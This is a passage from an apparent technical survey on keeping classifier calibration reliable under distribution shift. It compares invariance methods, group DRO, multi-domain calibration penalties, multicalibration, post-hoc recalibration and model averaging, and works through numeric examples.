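In Colored MNIST, one of the four datasets, the relation between colour and label changes. In the other three, mainly the appearance of the images changes. Rotated MNIST has digits turned by 15 to 75 degrees in training and upright digits at test. PACS has seven classes, with cartoons, photographs and sketches in training and art at test. VLCS combines four photograph collections that share five classes, and the team kept one collection for testing.

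On Colored MNIST, ERM and IRM Game were worse calibrated in the test environment than in training. The other four methods had similar, fairly low calibration errors in both environments. Raising $\lambda$ in IRMv1 lowered the test ECE, and strengthening the bottleneck in IB-IRM lowered the ECE and raised accuracy. A network that drifts towards predicting a constant 0.5 would show the same improvements, because its accuracy would rise from below 20% to 50%. The team also selected the models by their accuracy in the test environment.

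For the other datasets, the team stopped training early so that the methods had similar test accuracy. The table gives averages over the three datasets, with ECE in percentage points. The last column is the variance of the ECE across training and test environments.

| Method | Test accuracy | Test ECE | Variance of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4% | 10.2 | 13.4 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1% | 13.8 | 31.1 |
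| IB-IRM | 76.8% | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| BIRM | 75.0% | 11.0 | 20.2 |
| IRM Game | 76.7% | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| PAIR | 75.5% | 11.5 | 17.0 |

IRMv1 was less well calibrated than ERM on average, mostly because of VLCS, where its test ECE was 22.8 and ERM's was 12.6. IB-IRM had the lowest average test ECE. IRM Game had a slightly lower average variance than IB-IRM in Yoshida and Naganuma's figures, although they credit IB-IRM with the lowest. IB-IRM had the lowest test ECE on Rotated MNIST and VLCS, and PAIR had the lowest on PACS. Some of the differences are uncertain because there were three training runs per method. For example, ERM's variance on PACS was 19.9, with a reported spread of 17.4.

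The bottleneck may improve calibration without making the model more invariant. Yoshida and Naganuma suggest that it keeps the network from fitting its training labels too closely, which limits overconfidence. Ordinary regularisation has the same effect, so a comparison with a regularised ERM network would help determine whether invariance contributes to the improvement.

They conclude that invariance and calibration across environments are "empirically equivalent". Calibration in every environment implies invariance by definition, because the label frequency at each output is then the same everywhere. The converse is based on the observation that models with equal ECE in the training and test environments usually had a low ECE in both. In the table, methods with a lower test ECE also tend to have a lower variance.

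The data support this tendency, but equal ECE is a poor test of invariance. In the two-feature example, the ERM predictor has an ECE of 0.043 in each training environment, so the variance is zero. But it is underconfident in one environment and overconfident in the other, and the label frequencies at both of its confidence levels differ between the two. Yoshida and Naganuma's argument rules out this case by assuming that models are overconfident at every confidence level in every environment. Part of the correlation also follows from the definition of ECE, which cannot be negative, because values that are all close to zero must have a small variance. Some runs of IRM Game were about equally badly calibrated in training and test, which contradicts strict equivalence.

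### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) also uses information about where each example came from, but it minimises the loss of the worst group and has no invariance constraint:

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ R^g(f).$$

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under some regularity conditions, a model that minimises the worst group loss is also a stationary point of a weighted average of the group losses. If the model is flexible and trained with log loss, it is therefore calibrated on a reweighted mixture of the groups, and its confidence depends on which groups the team defines.

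If the groups are the two training environments of the two-feature example, robust training puts all its weight on the harder one, where colour is wrong 20% of the time. The model still follows colour, with a confidence of 0.923 when the features agree and 0.571 when they conflict. In the test environment its accuracy is 10%, the same as for ERM, and its ECE falls only from 0.641 to 0.577. Other weightings can produce a model suited to any colour error rate between 10% and 20%, but the rate in the test environment is 90%.

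If the groups are instead defined by both label and colour, robust training gives equal weight to the cases where colour predicts the label correctly and those where it does not, so colour carries no information about the label in the reweighted data. Training then produces the shape-only predictor, which has a loss of 0.562 in every group. Defining these groups requires recording the colour of each training example, which means knowing in advance which feature is spurious.

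Reweighting can also damage calibration on the original population. If 30% of patients are ill and the weights make the two classes equally important, the model learns probabilities for a population in which half are ill. A patient with a true risk of 20% then gets a prediction of 37%. Bayes' rule can undo this shift if the final weights are known. Neither the shift nor the correction applies to a network that memorises its training set, because the weights then have little effect.

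### Using the spurious feature safely

Ignoring colour wastes information when colour is strongly related to the label at the new site, even if the relation is reversed. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, propose learning from the invariant predictions how to use the spurious features at test time, without test labels.

The two-feature example shows why this can work. In an unlabelled batch from the test environment, shape and colour agree on 30% of the images. If shape is still right 75% of the time, colour is right with probability $c$, and their errors are independent for a given label, the expected agreement is

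$$0.75\,c+0.25\,(1-c)=0.25+0.5\,c.$$

Setting this to 0.30 gives $c=0.10$, the true value. Treating the predictions from shape as correct labels, without correcting for their errors, would have given $c=0.30$. The model can now use colour as evidence for the opposite label. When the features conflict, which happens in 70% of cases, it predicts the label indicated by shape with a confidence of 0.964. When they agree, it predicts the opposite label with a confidence of 0.75. Its accuracy is 90%, compared with 75% for shape alone, and it is calibrated.

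The estimate needs a reasonably large batch, because its standard error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 images but about 20 with 20 images. It also assumes that the two features' errors are independent, which cannot be confirmed from unlabelled data. Suppose colour is right 60% of the time at a new site, but blur tends to affect both features at once, so that both are wrong for 20% of images instead of the 10% expected under independence. The features then agree on 75% of the images, and the formula gives $c=1$. The model would follow colour with complete confidence, even though colour is wrong for 40% of the images.

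## Calibrating a model on several domains at once

A model that relies on a spurious feature can be calibrated on pooled data but miscalibrated in each environment in the pool. A team that has recorded where each example came from can check for this before it has data from a new site. Wald and colleagues proposed using calibration in every training environment to detect models that rely on spurious features, and to train models that avoid them.

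### The sign of a spurious feature in the training data

In the two-feature example, the ERM predictor makes every prediction at one of two confidence levels. The table shows its accuracy at each level.

| Confidence | Accuracy in the pool | Accuracy where colour is wrong 10% of the time | Accuracy where colour is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.944 (features agree) | 0.944 | 0.964 | 0.923 |
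| 0.654 (features conflict) | 0.654 | 0.750 | 0.571 |

When the features conflict, the predictor is underconfident by 10 percentage points in one environment and overconfident by 8 in the other. A thousand held-out images from each environment would be enough to detect this, because the 18-point difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 4 points. With a hundred from each, the standard error would be about 12 points, and a tester could easily miss the difference.

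Multi-domain calibration rules out such differences. If $f(X)$ is the predicted probability of a positive label, it requires

$$P(Y=1\mid f(X)=p,\ E=e)=p$$

for every training environment $e$ and every output $p$ that occurs there.

A classifier that meets this condition is invariant, and Wald and colleagues prove that the converse almost holds. An invariant classifier need not be calibrated, but its calibration errors are easy to correct. If, at every hospital, 75% of the patients with an output of 0.9 are ill, replacing 0.9 with 0.75 corrects that output everywhere. Doing this for each output calibrates the classifier in every training environment without increasing its squared error in any of them.

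### From the training environments to a new one

A model that is calibrated in two environments is also calibrated on any mixture of them. Wald and colleagues note that this extends to every distribution that is a linear combination of the training distributions. The weights may be negative, so the new environment can lie far outside the range of the training environments.

The test environment of the two-feature example is such a case. The frequency of each combination of label, shape and colour depends linearly on colour's error rate, which is 0.9 = 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 at test. The test distribution is therefore eight times the distribution with a 20% error rate minus seven times the one with a 10% error rate. For each output, the difference between accuracy and confidence, multiplied by the share of cases with that output, combines with the same weights of 8 and −7. If this product is zero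 for every output in both training environments, it is also zero at test.

By the same arithmetic, approximate calibration may not be enough. The ERM predictor's gaps have equal size and opposite signs in the two training environments, so at test they are 8 + 7 = 15 times as large. Its ECE rises from 0.043 in each training environment to 0.641 at test. A predictor with the same pattern of signs and an ECE of only 0.01 in each training environment would have an ECE of 0.15 at test.

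Two environments are not enough when there are many spurious features. Wald and colleagues prove a theorem for features that are normally distributed given the label. The distributions of the invariant features are the same in every environment, while those of the $d_{sp}$ spurious features change. If a linear classifier $f(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$ is calibrated in more than $2d_{sp}$ training environments in general position, it gives every spurious feature a weight of zero. It is therefore calibrated in every other environment of this kind, including those where the spurious features' relationship to the label reverses.

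The proof looks at the score $s=w\cdot x$, which also follows a bell curve for each label. Suppose the labels are 1 and −1, the score has averages $m_e$ and $-m_e$ for them in environment $e$, and its variance is $v_e$. If $\eta$ is the share of positive labels, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid s,e)}{P(Y=-1\mid s,e)}=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}+\frac{2m_e}{v_e}\,s.$$

A calibrated classifier must therefore have the same ratio $m_e/v_e$ in every environment. Weights that ignore the spurious features satisfy this because $m_e$ and $v_e$ are then constant across environments. Other weights can satisfy it only by coincidence, which becomes less likely with each additional environment.

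For example, let an invariant feature have averages of ±1 and a variance of 1. A spurious feature has averages of ±1 and a variance of 1 in the first environment, and averages of ±2 and a variance of 2 in the second. If the score is the sum of the two features, $m_e/v_e$ is 2/2 in the first environment and 3/3 in the second, so a classifier based on the sum can be calibrated in both. In a third environment, where the spurious feature has averages of ±1 and a variance of 2, the ratio is 2/3, so the same classifier can't be calibrated in all three. The "general position" condition excludes sets of environments in which the ratios coincide like this across the whole set, and almost all sufficiently large sets meet it. If the spurious features within each environment are uncorrelated and share one variance, $d_{sp}+2$ environments are enough, one more than IRM needs.

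A classifier whose weights are all zero also satisfies the theorem. It predicts the overall label frequency for every input, which is calibrated because that frequency is the same in every environment. Wald and colleagues prove a stronger result for linear regression, where some features cause the label and their distribution may shift. If the average label differs between at least two environments, a constant prediction cannot match both averages. With enough environments, a calibrated regression must then give the causal features the correct weights and the spurious features zero weight.

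The theorems assume linear models, unlimited data, no hidden variables and no direct effect of the environment on the label. They also need many environments. Camelyon17, the set of tissue images, comes from five hospitals, so holding one out for testing leaves four, which is enough for the classification theorem only if there is a single spurious feature. Wald and colleagues treat the theory as motivation for their methods, not as a full justification.

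### Selecting a model by its calibration

The simplest of the three methods from Wald and colleagues requires no change to training. A team trains several models, discards those whose accuracy on held-out data from the training domains is below a chosen threshold, and selects the remaining model with the lowest average ECE across those domains. In their experiments, Wald and colleagues recalibrated all the candidates before comparing them, because a badly calibrated model may need only a simple correction.

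They tested this on Colored MNIST with 100 networks from each of three training methods: ERM, IRMv1 and their own calibration penalty. Across the networks, accuracy in the test environment had a correlation of −0.92 with average ECE in the training environments and −0.59 with the IRMv1 penalty. With the error rates of the two-feature example, selecting by training accuracy alone gave a network that was 85.4% accurate in training and 11.0% at test. Selecting by ECE, with a floor on training accuracy set below 75%, gave a test accuracy of 65.0%.

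The result depends on the minimum accuracy required of a model. The best shape-only predictor is 75% accurate in training, so any higher minimum excludes it, and test accuracy fell sharply when the team raised the minimum above 75%. The team knew this limit for Colored MNIST, but a hospital would not know how accurate its best invariant model could be.

A floor that is too low causes a different failure, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. They saved 51 versions of a network during each of 540 training runs, covering five training methods and three image datasets. On OfficeHome, which contains pictures of everyday objects in several styles, selecting by ECE without a floor chose the untrained network in 94.4% of runs. An untrained network can have a low ECE because its confidence and accuracy are both low. The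 selected versions averaged 2.55% accuracy on the unseen domain.

Liu and colleagues then considered only versions within half a percentage point of the best training-domain accuracy, and ranked them by a combination of log loss and calibration error for each class. They developed this rule on one dataset and tested it in 360 runs on the other two. Selecting by this rule instead of by accuracy lowered a squared version of ECE on the unseen domains from 2.77 to 2.48 on OfficeHome and from 9.10 to 8.90 on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs. Accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.5.

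These gains are small. The log loss on OfficeHome fell from 4.27 to 4.24, which is still worse than the 4.17 from giving all 65 classes equal probability. The team also chose how to combine the two measures after the tests had begun, which makes that part of the result exploratory. The team proves that no rule based only on the training domains can always select the most accurate version on a new domain. If two versions disagree about an input, a new domain could consist of that input alone, with a label that makes either version right.

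Calibration on a single training domain seems a poor guide to calibration elsewhere. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods by ECE for eight models that interpret medical images and text. The ranking on the original dataset agreed only weakly with the ranking on images from other sources. Each type of image had only one original dataset, so the benchmark did not test calibration averaged over several environments.

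### Recalibrating for the worst environment

The next method adjusts the outputs of a trained model. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing function $z$ that maps the model's outputs to new probabilities with the lowest squared error on held-out data. If the data are pooled, the errors in different environments can still cancel. Wald and colleagues therefore minimise the squared error in the worst environment:

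$$z^*=\arg\min_{z}\ \max_{e}\ \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\big(z(f_{e,i})-y_{e,i}\big)^2,$$

where $f_{e,i}$ is the model's output for example $i$ of environment $e$, $y_{e,i}$ is its label and $N_e$ is the number of examples.

Calibrating on several domains at once does little to improve the ERM predictor in the two-feature example. It gives the same probabilities as group DRO on the two training environments, so the predictor still relies on colour and remains badly overconfident at test time.

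The outputs contain enough information for a much better correction. The predicted probability that the label is 1 is 0.944 when both features are 1, 0.654 when only colour is 1, 0.346 when only shape is 1, and 0.056 when neither is. Mapping 0.944 and 0.346 to 0.75, and the other two to 0.25, would produce the shape-only predictor. But this maps 0.346 to a higher value than 0.654, which a non-decreasing function cannot do. The only non-decreasing correction that is calibrated in both environments maps every output to 0.5.

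### A calibration penalty during training

The third method, Calibration Loss Over Environments (CLOvE), can change which features a model uses. It adds a penalty for miscalibration in each environment to the ordinary loss $\ell^e$:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_e \ell^e(f_\theta)+\lambda\sum_e r^e(f_\theta),$$

$$r^e(f_\theta)=\frac{1}{m_e^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-p_i)(c_j-p_j)\,k(p_i,p_j).$$

The second sum runs over all pairs of the $m_e$ examples from environment $e$. The confidence on example $i$ is $p_i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The function $k$ gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. Wald and colleagues used $k(p,p')=e^{-2.5(p-p')^2}$, which is 1 for equal confidences and 0.81 for confidences of 0.944 and 0.654. If a model is overconfident at some level, most products for pairs near that level are positive, and the penalty rises. If the share of right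 answers matches the confidence, the positive and negative products cancel. Unlike ECE, the penalty needs no bins and changes smoothly with the confidence, so gradient descent can reduce it.

With unlimited data, the penalty is zero only if confidence matches accuracy at every confidence level in every training environment. The ERM predictor in the two-feature example has a penalty of about 0.0017 in each environment. The shape-only predictor has a lower objective than the ERM predictor only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 124.

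Wald and colleagues show that, in examples of this kind, the penalty is zero for exactly two relevant predictors, the best shape-only predictor and a constant 0.5. It therefore excludes the colour-dependent solutions that IRMv1 allows when shape is reliable. Of the two remaining predictors, the shape-only one has the lower ordinary loss.

They tested this on images by swapping the roles of the features. Colour was wrong 5% of the time in every domain, while the digit was wrong 10% or 20% of the time in training and 90% at test. Most CLOvE networks had a test log loss close to that of the best invariant classifier. The IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective was close to the solution that uses the digit. When the digit was the invariant feature, with a 5% error rate, CLOvE had difficulty finding the invariant classifier because the network misread digits about as often as the labels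 were wrong.

A penalty of zero does not guarantee multi-domain calibration, which applies to the probability of illness. Like ECE, the penalty uses only the model's confidence in its answer, so errors on "ill" answers can cancel errors on "healthy" ones.

Memorisation is a further problem because a network that fits every training example with a confidence near 1 incurs almost no penalty on those examples, however badly calibrated it is on new ones. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that, in a simple setting, a learning rule that fits all its training data cannot satisfy invariance conditions of this type. The larger CLOvE experiments reduced this risk by training a small network on validation data, using features from a network trained on other examples.

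### Accuracy and calibration on unseen domains

These experiments used WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts. FMoW contains satellite images to classify by land use, with test images from later years than the training images. Camelyon17 tests tumour detection at a new hospital. CivilComments concerns toxic online comments that mention different demographic groups. The table shows how Wald and colleagues' methods changed the accuracy of networks first trained by ERM.

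| Dataset and measure | ERM | Pooled isotonic regression | Worst-environment isotonic regression | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, worst region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments, average over groups | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

CLOvE had the highest accuracy in all three rows, but part of the gain came from pooled recalibration, which provided 13 of the 17 percentage points on CivilComments. Isotonic regression preserves the order of a model's outputs, so on the two tasks with binary labels it can raise accuracy only by moving the threshold between the two answers. The Camelyon17 figures varied considerably over four runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points for ERM and 5 for CLOvE. The comparison doesn't include a network with the same final layers trained on the same validation data using ordinary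 loss alone, so some of CLOvE's gain may come from the extra training rather than from calibration.

The figures in the table are accuracies. Wald and colleagues found that lower ECE in the training domains went with higher accuracy in the unseen domains, but they did not tabulate ECE for the unseen domains. Their closest evidence about the quality of the probabilities there is the test log loss on Colored MNIST, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

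Calibration error can be much higher on a new domain than on the domains used for calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* describes a network calibrated on postal digits and house numbers that had an ECE of 1.5% on data from those two sources and 16.2% on MNIST digits. The 1.5% covers both sources together, so the network may not have been well calibrated on each. Zhang and colleagues' method had an ECE of 2.4% under shift on Camelyon17, the lowest of the methods they compared, but it removes fine visual detail and does not calibrate each hospital separately.

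### Calibration on many overlapping groups

Hospitals are only one way to divide patients. A model could be calibrated at every hospital and still be overconfident for women over 60. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to protect such groups from discrimination. It requires calibration on every group in a large collection, and the groups may overlap. In its general form, each group is a function $h$ that gives every input a weight, and the condition is

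$$\mathbb E\big[(Y-f(X))\,h(X)\mid f(X)\big]=0\quad\text{for every } h\in\mathcal H.$$

For an ordinary group, $h$ is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else.

Multicalibration algorithms search for a group and an output level where the prediction is wrong on average, correct it, and repeat. Suppose 5% of patients belong to one group and have an output of 0.8, but only 70% of them are ill. Changing their output to 0.7 lowers the mean squared error by 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005. The error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so at most 2,000 corrections of this size are possible.

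ERM does not make all of these corrections automatically. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that models trained by ERM alone were often not multicalibrated, while a later correction step reliably achieved multicalibration. In simulations from *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), flexible models often predicted better overall than a linear model but had larger average errors within subgroups. Ye and Li also found that stopping early helps, because too many corrections can raise the overall loss.

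*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a recent result that, for finite collections of groups, the number of examples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many examples, compared with four times as many for a single estimated frequency.

Multicalibration can protect a model against covariate shift. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) studied how to estimate averages in a new population from data on another. The usual method, propensity scoring, reweights the original data to resemble each new population and needs a separate calculation every time. A single multicalibrated predictor can compete with it without any data from the new population, because the weights, which are the density ratios $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, can serve as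 groups $h$. If the right ratio is in $\mathcal H$, the condition above is exactly calibration in the new population.

Recall the score of 0.8 that covers two equally large groups with disease rates of 0.95 and 0.65. At a hospital where they make up 10% and 90% of the patients with this score, the weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted average error is

$$0.5\times0.2\times(0.95-0.8)+0.5\times1.8\times(0.65-0.8)=-0.12,$$

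which is the overconfidence of 12 percentage points at that hospital. A predictor that is multicalibrated on the two groups would give them 0.95 and 0.65, and it would remain calibrated in any proportions.

The guarantee depends on choosing suitable groups in advance. *HappyMap* (2023), which extends the result from averages to individual predictions, states that the predictor performs comparably to the best weights in the chosen collection. If the true ratio is not in that collection, even the best weights may be inaccurate. Ye and Li also conclude that the benefit depends on how well the collection represents the ratio.

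### Groups that depend on the label

Calibrating a model on groups defined only by inputs does not protect against a change in the relation between colour and label. In the two-feature example, the ERM predictor gives the correct pooled probability for each combination of shape and colour. It is therefore multicalibrated on the pool for every group defined by those features, but its ECE at test is 0.641.

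*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lets the weights depend on the label as well. To represent the environment where colour is wrong 10% of the time, one weights the pooled examples by 0.90/0.85 = 1.06 if colour matches the label and by 0.10/0.15 = 0.67 if it does not. Multicalibration with these weights is equivalent to calibration in that environment. Wald and colleagues proved that such multicalibration and invariance are equivalent when both hold exactly, and Wu and colleagues prove that they are also equivalent when both hold only approximately. The 2024 paper's result also covers target distributions outside the training environments, provided the collection contains the corresponding weights.

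A predictor cannot always be calibrated on every group in a collection. The true probability always satisfies the condition when the groups depend only on inputs, but there may be no solution when they depend on the label. For example, if the label itself is one of the weights, the prediction has to equal the label every time, which is impossible when the label is noisy. Adding more possible shifts can therefore rule out every useful predictor.

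Wu and colleagues built an algorithm called MC-Pseudolabel on this idea. At each output level, it fits the labels using the group weights, which may depend on the label. A new model then learns to predict the fitted values from the inputs alone, and the process repeats. They compared it with CLOvE and other methods on two regression tasks. One task was to predict income for occupations absent from training. When the team chose settings using only the training domains, the error was 0.487 for ERM, 0.455 for CLOvE and 0.428 for MC-Pseudolabel. A model trained on the target occupations had an error of 0.332.

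The other task was to estimate wealth from satellite images of new countries. The score was the lower of two correlations between predicted and actual wealth, one for urban areas and one for rural areas. CLOvE scored 0.51 when the team chose its settings with labelled data from outside the training countries, 0.46 when they used average performance in training, and 0.42 when they used performance in the worst training environment. Without outside data, ERM scored 0.48 and MC-Pseudolabel scored 0.50. These differences are within the variation between runs. Wu and colleagues attribute CLOvE's decline to $\lambda$, whose best value depends on the shift. They measured prediction error and correlation, so neither task tests whether a classifier's probabilities stay calibrated on a new domain.

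## Recalibrating after training and averaging over models

A team with labelled data from only one source cannot calibrate across domains. It can still recalibrate a trained model on held-out examples, or train several models and average their predictions. Recalibration takes seconds, whereas averaging multiplies the compute needed for training and prediction by the number of models.

### Fitting a correction on held-out data

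Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T=1$, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At $T=2$, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classes stay in the same order, so the network's answers and accuracy do not change. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

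To find $T$, one computes the network's logits on held-out examples and picks the temperature that gives the lowest average log loss, without changing the network. Suppose a two-class network has a logit of 4 in favour of its answer on every held-out example, a confidence of 0.982, but is right on 88% of them. Log loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.88, which corresponds to a logit of 2, so $T = 4/2 = 2$. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, instead choose the temperature at which mean confidence equals accuracy.

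When confidence varies between cases, a single temperature has to be a compromise. For two classes, the best temperature only has to meet the same condition as a zero IRMv1 penalty, so overconfidence at one confidence level can cancel underconfidence at another.

Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can correct each score separately, as long as a higher score never gets a lower probability. It goes through the scores from lowest to highest and, wherever the observed frequency drops, merges the neighbouring scores and gives them their average frequency. It repeats this until no drop remains. The counts in this example are made up.

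| Score | Held-out patients | Share who are ill | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With 100 patients per score, each share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the drop from 0.68 to 0.62 is probably noise. The other corrected values are just as noisy, which is why isotonic regression needs more held-out data than temperature scaling. With more than two classes, fitting one curve per class can also change which class the network predicts. Roschewitz and colleagues found that a method combining such curves with temperature scaling tended to lower balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in each class.

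### Why the correction may not transfer

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression both estimate how often the model is right at each score on data like the held-out set. In the two-feature example, the ERM predictor is perfectly calibrated on the training pool, so the best temperature is 1, isotonic regression leaves every output unchanged, and the test ECE stays at 0.641.

A better temperature would hardly help. The probability of the predicted answer exceeds 0.5 at every positive temperature, because dividing a positive logit by a positive number leaves it positive. Test accuracy is 0.10, so the ECE is above 0.40 at any such temperature. Test log loss is lowest in the limit as $T$ grows without bound, where the predictor outputs 0.5 for every input.

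Even with labels from the test environment, isotonic regression would not help if it adjusts the probability that the label is 1. The predictor's ranking is almost exactly backwards there, so the best non-decreasing correction is again a constant 0.5. Fitting the curve to confidence works better. It maps confidences of 0.944 and 0.654 to their true test accuracies, 0.25 and 0.036, which imply that the opposite answer is more likely. Data from the training environments could not have produced this curve. Conformal prediction, which outputs sets of answers instead of adjusted probabilities, depends on held-out data in a similar way.

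Natural shifts are usually milder than this reversal, but recalibration still loses much of its value under them. Kumar and colleagues used in-distribution data to calibrate both ordinary networks and networks trained for robustness. After calibration, average ECE rose from 1.6% in distribution to 11.3% under shift for the ordinary networks, and from 2.3% to 6.8% for the robust ones. Under shift, the ordinary network was sometimes more confident than the robust one but less accurate, so comparing their calibrated confidences would have favoured the wrong model.

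In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images corrupted by 16 types of distortion at five intensities each. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE under weak distortion, but the ECE rose significantly as the distortion grew, though temperature scaling still helped compared with no correction. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, nearly every other method they tried, apart from the uncorrected network, had a better Brier score than temperature scaling.

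### Averaging networks that disagree

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks with the same design, each trained on the full dataset from different random starting weights. If three of five networks predict "ill" and two predict "healthy", each with a confidence of 0.9, the average probability of illness is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/5 = 0.58. The average would be 0.9 if all five predicted "ill", so averaging lowers confidence only when the networks disagree about the answer.

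Disagreement also determines how much the ensemble improves on its members. Let $s_m$ be the probability from member $m$, $\bar s$ the average over $M$ members, and $y$ the label. For the halved Brier score,

$$(\bar s-y)^2=\frac1M\sum_m(s_m-y)^2-\frac1M\sum_m(s_m-\bar s)^2.$$

The ensemble's score is the members' average score minus the spread of their predictions. In the example with three votes to two, the spread is 0.154, so if the patient is ill, the members' average score is 0.330 and the ensemble's is 0.176.

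Averaging doesn't help when the members rely on the same spurious feature. With unlimited data from the two-feature pool, ERM has a single best predictor, and every member converges to it whatever its starting weights. The members then make identical predictions, so an ensemble of a thousand networks has the same test ECE as one network, 0.641. For averaging to help, members need to rely on different features. Random starting weights may or may not produce that difference, so a team may have to train the members to differ.

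In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) report an experiment in which the benefit of averaging depended on the architecture. They altered ten pixels of each MNIST training image so that these pixels predicted the digit perfectly, and tested on images without this signal. For a fully connected network, an ensemble of ten was 88.73% accurate and a single network 88.70%, both with a log loss of 0.527. For a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, the ensemble raised accuracy from 48.6% to 73.0% and cut the log loss from 2.21 to 1.04. The convolutional networks must have differed in their errors much more than the fully connected ones. The added pixels carried no signal at test, so the experiment does not cover a feature whose relationship to the label reverses.

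Ovadia and colleagues' ensembles of ten networks were the most accurate method on corrupted images. They also had a lower ECE than the other methods under the stronger distortions, though the methods had similar ECE under weak ones. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better under medium or strong distortion, so extra capacity was not the cause. Ensembles of up to 50 networks improved results further, but five networks were enough for most of the improvement.

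### Averaging over a posterior

An ensemble is a crude version of a Bayesian model average. The Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution over the network's weights, updates it with the training data, and averages the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability:

$$p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw.$$

Izmailov and colleagues report that a close approximation to the average prediction over many plausible weight settings does badly under covariate shift, even though the settings should disagree about unfamiliar inputs and so reduce overconfidence. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network averaged in this way was over 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary one on standard test images. On heavily pixelated images, however, it was only 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

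Their explanation begins with the pixels near the edge of MNIST images, which are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value zero, so its weight is multiplied by zero and does not affect the fit. The training data therefore contain no information about this weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the weight to zero, because a larger value adds to the penalty without reducing the loss.

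If noise raises 100 of these pixels to 1, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the pixels' total contribution to a hidden unit is random, with a standard deviation of 1. In the ordinary network, their contribution is zero. Averaging over many weight settings does not cancel this random contribution, because the network is nonlinear. For example, a ReLU unit whose input is otherwise zero has an average output of 0.40.

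The same argument applies to any weighted sum of inputs that is constant across the training images. In convolutional networks, it applies to such sums within small patches. Adding noise to an image changes these sums, while rotating or rescaling it mostly preserves them. Consistent with this, the Bayesian networks were most competitive on rotated, scaled and shifted digits and did worst on noise, fog and changes in brightness.

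The damage to calibration was less uniform than the damage to accuracy. For a small convolutional network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Bayesian model averaging had, on average, better log loss and ECE than a single ordinary network. It was worse than the single network on the most severe pixelation and on one type of noise, and much worse than a deep ensemble under strong corruption. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member has near-zero weights on the uninformative directions. Bayesian approximations that need less compute, such as averaging over randomly disabled units, also stay close to ordinary training, which may be why they had looked so promising under shift.

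Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that allows little variation in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. With this prior, the Bayesian networks became competitive with deep ensembles on most corruptions. It did not help against the ten informative pixels, because these vary a lot in the training data and the new prior allows large weights on them. On those images, the convolutional network's Bayesian average with the standard prior was 64.3% accurate, better than a single network but worse than the ensemble. The evidence comes from small networks, since even these needed hours on eight accelerators.

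### Averaging a standard and a robust model

Kumar and colleagues average a standard ERM model with a model trained for robustness, for example by removing features thought to be spurious. They calibrate each model on in-distribution data and then average the probabilities. Calibration matters because an overconfident model dominates an average. In their analysis, multiplying one model's logits by a large number leaves its predicted classes unchanged but makes the combination predict the same class as that model on every input.

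The theory assumes that the two models' outputs are independent given the label, and it applies to adding their logits instead of averaging their probabilities. A colour-only and a shape-only model from the two-feature example fit this assumption. Adding their calibrated logits gives exactly the ERM predictor, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no other combination of the two has a lower in-distribution error.

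Outside the training distribution, the combination's accuracy depends on what happens to the spurious feature. If the feature is missing, as colour would be in grey images, the standard model assigns every class the same probability and the combination gives the robust model's answer. The combination is also at least as good as either model if the evidence from both weakens by the same factor. If the spurious feature reverses, the combination's accuracy lies between those of the two models. The theorems don't cover the common case in which the spurious feature is still visible and is the only feature that becomes less reliable. If colour is right 60% of the time and shape 75%, the combination follows colour and is 60% accurate.

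The table compares several combinations on the training pool and in the test environment where colour is wrong 90% of the time.

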